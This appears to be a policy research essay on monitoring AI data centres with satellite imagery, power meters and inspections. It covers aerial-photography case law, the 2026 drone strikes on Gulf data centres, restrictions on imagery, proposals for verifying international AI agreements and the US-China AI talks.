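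In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that photographing a factory site from the air was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The Environmental Protection Agency had inspected power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre site in Midland, Michigan. When Dow refused a second visit, the agency hired a commercial photographer instead of seeking a warrant. The photographer took pictures with a standard mapping camera from 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet. The majority compared the open areas of the site to an open field, which anyone flying overhead may look at.

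Dow, like du Pont, had relied on trade-secret law. The majority replied that the agency wanted the pictures to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. If the government ever did use them to compete, Dow might be able to claim compensation. The two decisions are therefore compatible, and together they put an American regulator in a much stronger position than a rival AI company.

The *Dow* majority warned that the government might need a warrant to use advanced equipment that the public could not generally get, such as satellite technology. That warning is much weaker now that anyone can order a sharp satellite image, though it could still matter for images from secret satellites. Thermal cameras raise a similar question. In 2001 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a thermal scan of a house, but its reasoning depended on the special privacy of a home, which a data centre does not have.

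*Christopher* seems a greater threat to organisations such as Epoch AI, which study building sites before the roof goes on. But du Pont's pipes could reveal a chemical process, while the foundations of a data hall mostly reveal its size and perhaps the layout of its racks. Companies often announce the size themselves to impress investors. The federal trade-secret law of 2016 also excludes lawful means of acquisition from its definition of improper means. A judge might well decide that buying a picture from a public catalogue is lawful, although the lawfulness of the flight did not persuade the judges in *Christopher*.

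A competitor could still learn something useful from the images, such as that a site will open late or that a company is installing more cooling than it has announced. The best reply is that large competitors can already buy the images and hear about construction from suppliers and former employees. The most valuable secrets, such as how a company trains its models, are not visible from above. A public monitor could also wait a few months before publishing its estimates, which would reduce their commercial value but keep them useful for checking long-term commitments.

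### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Amazon reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The next day, it said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reproduces that second statement.

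The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The resulting outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026), so people with no interest in AI or the war noticed them.

These were general cloud data centres, not frontier AI sites, and they may have been the first data centres attacked in a war. A frontier site would presumably be at least as tempting a target, because a training site is expensive, contains chips that are hard to replace, and may support military work. Since March, anyone who publishes a map of such places has had to seriously consider that an enemy may use it.

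It is much less clear that satellite pictures from American companies contributed to the attacks. *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review investigation, found no evidence that Iranian forces had used them. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news organisations reported that it was also getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. It also did not need a recent picture to find Amazon's buildings, since their locations were fixed.

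For the same reason, delaying new images protects a data centre less than it protects a ship or a group of soldiers. A picture of a convoy is nearly worthless to an attacker after a month, but an attacker could still use a year-old picture of a data centre to aim. New images would mainly help an attacker see whether a strike had worked and which parts were still standing.

The labels on the images are more worrying than the images. Destroying a substation or the cooling equipment could stop a data hall without penetrating its roof. Epoch AI explains how to recognise these parts because it needs them to estimate a site's power. An army with long-range drones has analysts who can recognise them without help, but a small group of saboteurs may not, so there is a reasonable case for publishing a site's total capacity and withholding the labelled image. However, that would make the estimate harder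 for outsiders to check, and independent checking is one of the main reasons to use commercial images.

### When a data centre becomes a security site

Governments can also restrict what people on the ground may record. During the war, Gulf authorities trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks detained dozens of locals and foreigners, according to CJR. A researcher in the Emirates who photographed a damaged data centre to confirm a satellite image would have taken a serious risk.

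China has had broader restrictions for years. Its Surveying and Mapping Law requires foreigners to get official approval before mapping anything in the country, including man-made structures, and to work with a Chinese partner. Rules issued in 2011 limited satellite images for open use to a resolution no finer than half a metre and a positional accuracy no better than 50 metres. Online maps in China also use a coordinate system that shifts locations by up to several hundred metres. In 2023 the government widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, without clearly defining them.

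These rules were not written for AI data centres, and they would do little to hide one from a foreign satellite. Even images at the half-metre limit show most of the equipment outside a data hall. The rules probably do more to limit analysts' access to the permits, local photographs and conversations they combine with the images, because Chinese law makes it dangerous to supply some of these to a foreigner.

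The United States is more open, but it has similar powers. A federal law lets the president prohibit unauthorised photography of vital military installations and equipment. An ordinary commercial data centre does not seem to qualify, but one on a military base might. The Air Force has offered companies land on several bases for data centres.

The obvious reply to governments that consider these sites sensitive is that their main rivals can already see them. American intelligence agencies learn very little from a published picture of a Chinese data centre, and Chinese agencies learn very little from one of an American data centre, so publication mainly informs everyone else.

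Unfortunately, that may be what a government dislikes. A government can tolerate a rival's knowledge more easily than a public argument about what the pictures show. Khrushchev was relaxed about American spy satellites in private while his diplomats condemned them, and the United States kept its satellite photographs secret for decades after Moscow knew about them. The American response to commercial images of the Iran war suggests this is still true.

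### How American pictures of the Gulf disappeared

Since 1992 American companies have needed a government licence to operate imaging satellites. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. According to CJR, no administration has formally used it. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. KeepTrack, a blog about satellites, also lists a long-standing limit on how sharp American companies' images of Israel could be. That limit is a closer model for protecting data centres, because it applied to a fixed place in peacetime as well as war.

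In 2020 the government narrowed its powers, partly because foreign satellites could take many of the same pictures. Any restriction now had to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites, began with a voluntary restriction. On 6 March 2026 it announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. It said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but that no government had required the change. "It is Planet's decision," a spokesperson said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited who could order new images or buy old ones, and said no government had told it to.

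The explanation changed on 4 April, when Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite-image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" of the region, as Shakil (2026) also reported for Reuters. Planet withheld all images of the region taken since 8 March and would release them only case by case. Vantor still said it had received no explicit request. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's email, unless the government approached the two companies differently or Vantor had received a request that it did not count as explicit.

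A voluntary request helps the government because the legal limits on a formal order presumably don't apply. It is also difficult to refuse, because the American government is the satellite companies' largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) attributes this point to Ollie Ballinger, an analyst of satellite images, in its summary of an article he co-wrote.

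Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that companies should not help an enemy choose targets, but thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent that. He guessed that officials wanted an indefinite delay because the pictures had been embarrassing. Commercial images had already helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit an elementary school, killing 175 people. The Washington Post later combined Iranian, European and older Planet images to count 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged. No official has confirmed Lair's guess, and the Pentagon and the other agencies involved have mostly declined to comment.

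The restrictions may not have deprived Iran of much. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran. The sanctions punished the companies for helping an enemy and did not amount to a claim that photographing American bases from space was illegal.

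The United States also asked the EU to delay satellite data for part of the Gulf of Oman. The EU Council's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), dated 13 July, approved a 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data. The coordinates in its annex cover open sea, so the aim was evidently to hide ships. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the zone more broadly as the Gulf, where the United States was enforcing a naval blockade. On 29 July the EU Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication void without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the delay went ahead.

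This restriction was small and would not have affected anyone studying a data centre on land. But Sentinel images are the free, government-run alternative to commercial ones, and an ally had persuaded the EU to agree to withhold some of them.

The American restrictions affected places with data centres. An analyst following construction in Ajman with Planet's images would have lost access to new ones in March. The effects also reached beyond the Middle East. In its October notice *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, Apollo Mapping, an American company that resells images, told customers that they might have had trouble ordering sharp pictures of some places in Europe and North America during the previous six months. It added that the restricted zones had recently shrunk a great deal. Planet had begun restoring its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews'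 *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but access was still partial in November.

The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and his co-author fear that the plan will give officials more influence over what the companies release. The Trump administration has also defunded the next mission of Landsat, a public alternative to these companies, and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over the work.

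Common Space, a non-profit co-founded by Bill Greer, who used to work for Maxar, wants to build a satellite that would not depend on any government's money, for use by journalists and humanitarian organisations. It still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control that will license the satellite.

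## Could a civilian programme make monitoring of AI data centres acceptable?

A civilian programme would add little to satellite monitoring, because nobody needs permission to photograph a data centre from orbit. It could do more for inspections inside the building, which need the host government's consent. A government might be more willing to admit inspectors to read electricity meters than to count chips.

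Vanguard's announcement left out its security purpose, but a civilian programme to monitor AI data centres could not work in quite the same way. Researchers have been publishing detailed plans for checking AI agreements since at least 2024, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes engineers who are developing the equipment. Any government that joined a scheme to measure data centres' water use would know that the measurements could also help check such agreements.

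### The argument for copying the 1955 plan

The argument has six premises:

1. Some government is refusing something the monitors need.
2. The civilian work is worth doing even if it never helps security.
3. That work involves the same act that the security programme will later need others to accept.
4. Other governments see the act and stay silent, or do it themselves.
5. The security programme can rely on their acceptance.
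6. The acceptance survives when people learn about the security purpose.

Vanguard did not meet all of these. Sputnik was the main reason satellites were accepted, and even then only their passage overhead was accepted. But there was no doubt about the Soviet refusal.

Huawei's campus at Horinger has no comparable protection, and satellites photograph it without needing China's consent. American companies did withhold pictures of the Gulf this year, but that was because of concerns about a war, which an analyst's peaceful intentions would not have resolved.

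*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. If that is right, China objects to the terms rather than to satellite monitoring, and civilian satellite images of cooling towers would not improve those terms. Governments would probably also refuse to let foreign inspectors walk around their data centres, and a civilian programme might help with that.

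The civilian work is worth doing. American state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to the news report *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In Pennsylvania, developers who want state permits must now make legally binding commitments on matters including energy affordability, environmental protection and transparency. They also need local approval before the state will review their applications. Officials need measurements to enforce these commitments.

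The American public would probably not object to closer scrutiny either. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes the poll and lists electricity use and emissions among the reasons people might want a slowdown. But the poll was about the speed of AI development, not data centres, and it is not evidence of what people in China think.

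This public concern creates a difficulty that Vanguard's scientists did not have, because measuring the density of the upper atmosphere threatened nobody's business. Monitoring a data centre's water use gives its opponents evidence to use at permit hearings, so companies may resent the civilian purpose as much as the security one. President Trump has aimed his warnings about losing the AI race largely at people who want to restrain data-centre construction or slow AI down. An environmental programme might therefore make it harder to win support for monitoring in Washington.

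A civilian satellite programme would already do the monitoring that an AI agreement would later need accepted, because both need the same pictures of the same fans. On the ground, the two may involve different work. Someone who reads a meter learns how much electricity a building uses, while someone checking an AI agreement may need to count chips, install cameras and find out what the chips are computing. A company's acceptance of the meter does not extend to those checks.

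A state's silence is also harder to interpret than it was in 1957. Epoch AI publishes estimates for Chinese sites under its own name, but acquiescence is about how states respond to other states. If Beijing ignores a private research group, that is weak evidence of what it would accept from the American government. China's own imaging satellites are better evidence, since they give it a reason not to demand consent for satellite imaging.

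The security programme could not rely much on acceptance of the civilian one. Both the State Department's lawyer and a leading Soviet jurist took the acceptance of the first satellites to cover only peaceful flights. Permission to enter a building is narrower still, because the host can limit it to certain rooms, dates and instruments. Satellites could keep flying until the practice became customary because nobody could easily stop them, but a guard can stop an inspector at the gate, so no custom of entry can develop without the host's cooperation.

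If a civilian programme were found to be hiding intelligence gathering, satellite imaging would continue, but inspections might have to stop. UNSCOM was doing its declared job, yet reports of hidden American antennas still helped end it.

### What proposed agreements want from satellites

Satellite photographs would be a small part of any serious AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Six use satellites, seven would keep a register of where AI chips are, and seven would send inspectors into data centres. Six would also allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a place it finds suspicious.

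These schemes use satellites to find undeclared data centres. The great advantage of satellites is that a government can use them on its own, whereas it needs help from the power companies to monitor electricity demand.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites of about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual. At about 1 megawatt, a site's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

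Their main evidence comes from software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This doesn't rule out the view that sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss, because recognising a data centre in a test sample is much easier than finding one in a country full of factories. The result also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the software would flag by mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis. The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. If somebody is, they say, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible.

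How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Most proposals that limit training do so by capping the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

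An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. The smallest site a satellite can reliably find has 10,000 of them. If they averaged 40% of their peak, they would break the stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. They would take about eight years to break the looser limit of 10²⁷, which is too slow to be much use. A hidden site with 100,000 of these chips could break the looser limit in under ten months.

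Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips draw less power than many small shops, and satellites will not find them. An AI agreement that relied mainly on satellites could limit only very large sites.

That is why the proposals also call for several other measures. Owners would declare most existing chips when the agreement began, which would bring those chips under monitoring. Inspectors would then check the declarations, and factory records would account for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if those records were complete, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

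Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips, and better methods of distributed training will let many scattered sites work together as one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are even less interested in satellites. They describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement:

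- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images appear below these, among "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement them.

Satellite monitoring would still need some protection, because concealing a data centre is cheap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. An agreement could also copy the 1972 promises not to interfere with monitoring or hide from it. But those promises made an exception for existing construction practices, which would now cover Amazon's standard data centre. That design has no visible fans, and anyone could claim to have chosen a similar one for business reasons. Negotiators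 would probably have to specify which equipment must stay visible, or accept that some buildings would need a visit.

### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The United States and China have no AI agreement of this kind to verify, and they spent much of 2026 arranging to talk. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, two years after the last official one.

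On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi then met at the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. They did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

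In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

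Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

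Verification does not appear in Berkowitz's list of the September outcomes or in The Straits Times' report of Bessent's speech. This is unsurprising, because there was little to verify. Each government decides for itself when to send an alert and which testing methods to share. The promise about military decisions is a real commitment, but it concerns what happens in a command post, which satellite images of data centres cannot show.

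Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. Some Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. One of them, Chen, quoted by Asia Times, called Trump's approach a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and said Washington wanted rules that would keep other countries at a disadvantage. The talks continued after the vote, which slightly weakens his case. But his view is supported by the United States' tightening of restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

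### Four possible programmes

A civilian programme could begin without waiting for a treaty. Here are three that might, along with a fourth option that drops the civilian framing altogether:

| Design | Who would run it | What it would collect | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, water and emissions accounts | National statistics or environment agencies, perhaps with a UN body | Meter readings, water use, generator emissions, images to check them | Which chips a site has and what they compute |
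| Public research | Non-profits and universities | Commercial images, permits, company statements, chip sales | Hidden sites, and who is using known ones |
| International technical agency | Member governments | Declarations, safety tests, later audits and inspections | Whether a powerful state that refuses inspection is complying |
| Declared verification | The parties to an agreement | Chip records, inspections, power data, satellite images | Small hidden sites and secret advances in software |

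#### Energy, water and emissions accounts

A civilian programme is the closest equivalent to Vanguard. Residents and grid operators would probably trust the figures if an established agency published them, since they already rely on such agencies for other statistics. The data-sharing duty in the UN's 1986 principles would apply to an environmental programme, which might reassure the countries it observed.

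Companies would be harder to win over. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, arguing that the agency had misused an emergency procedure. Within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Since a civilian agency had this much trouble collecting electricity data from companies in its own country, an international one would probably struggle at first too.

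AI would also be hard to identify from the accounts. Data centres use electricity steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. The electricity figures would be most useful for sites already known to contain AI chips, but even there they would understate growth when an operator installed more efficient chips.

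#### Public research

Epoch AI already does this, and anyone can check its reasoning. Koopmanschap and Barten also used its data on chip owners to see how many chips were unaccounted for. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of these too, leaving around a million.

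This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre, something no satellite could provide. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million missing chips could in principle make up a site of the same order as Colossus 2, the largest in Epoch AI's database. The records alone do not rule this out, though it is hard to believe that anyone could hide so many chips in one place.

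Trust is likely to divide along national lines. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a Western organisation that depends partly on American satellite companies for its images. The worldwide seismograph network eased such suspicion by letting local universities run the stations. A Chinese university could likewise apply Epoch AI's published methods to American sites while an American team studied Chinese ones. Each could then publish its estimates and criticise the other's. This exchange would be cheap and would fit the practical cooperation that Xiao recommends. It would also give both governments some experience of arguing about estimates in public, which they would need under any agreement.

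#### An international technical agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would support research and share the benefits of AI, and would also develop safeguards and check that countries followed them. Both purposes would be public from the start, so this would be open dual use.

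It would also introduce inspection gradually. The agency would begin with safety tests of advanced models and cooperation between national AI safety institutes, then develop safeguards and start to monitor compliance, and finally try audits and inspections of data centres. The 1955 plan also put the less threatening work first, but here nobody would need to conceal the later steps.

Countries would join partly to get chips, because Belfield would let a country import the most advanced ones only if it complied with the safeguards. That could persuade a country that wants to build large data centres and makes no chips of its own. It would be less persuasive to China, where Huawei produces AI chips and the government has seen Washington use exports to put pressure on other countries. The United States would gain even less, and its president has just opposed global rules for AI.

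The nuclear model has the same weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect the Emirates thoroughly but the two leading countries hardly at all.

Nuclear inspection shows how satellites and inspectors might work together. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea, and its governing board looked at American satellite photographs of them. The photographs gave the agency specific places to ask about, but they could not force North Korea to allow access. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

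#### Declared verification

The remaining option is to say openly that the monitoring is meant to check compliance with an AI agreement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Each country could also use its own intelligence agencies. The parties would look for chips by combining company reports, supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

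Both governments would have to trust the equipment, even if they did not trust each other much. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using devices that experts from both sides have examined. Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

The drawback of this option is that it needs an agreement first, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs is missing. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. A civilian programme postpones the argument over these problems, but several years of water statistics would not settle it, and whether monitoring happens probably depends on how it is resolved.

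### Would a civilian programme help inspectors get inside?

It might, if it persuaded countries to admit inspectors they would otherwise refuse. Scher and Thiergart say that countries could start physical inspections immediately if they had access. Inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none were removed. Most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development.

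Energy accounting and AI verification also both need trustworthy power meters. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which an operator declares what its chips have been doing and sensors check whether the declared jobs add up to the expected total. Suppose a site's chips used enough electricity in a month to run flat out for 700 hours, but the declared jobs account for only 500. The operator would have to explain the other 200. Engineers working on an energy programme could learn to seal a meter, detect tampering and compare readings with the grid operator's figures, and these skills would carry over to AI verification.

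The overlap has limits, however. An energy agency needs monthly or perhaps hourly totals for the whole building. Someone trying to work out what the chips were doing would want much finer readings, perhaps every second and for each row of servers. Such readings might reveal something about how a company trains its models, so the operator would be right to be suspicious if inspectors asked for them in the name of energy efficiency.

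So the meters would need two declared purposes and a written limit on what they recorded. The 1955 approach was attractive mainly because nobody had to discuss the awkward purpose in advance. Declaring both purposes would give that up, but the programme could still start with a small, tolerable task, which still seems useful. A country that agreed to sealed meters at one data centre would be accepting real monitoring, but could stop after a year if it disliked the result.

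Technical cooperation may still fail to secure agreement to on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. By then the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Better seismographs could reduce the number of suspicious tremors that needed inspection, but they could not address Soviet leaders' belief that the inspectors would be spies. Largely for that reason, the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

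An AI agreement might begin the same way, by limiting only the very large sites that satellites can see. Meanwhile, the dialogue that Bessent described would be a natural place to propose a trial of sealed meters at one American and one Chinese data centre.
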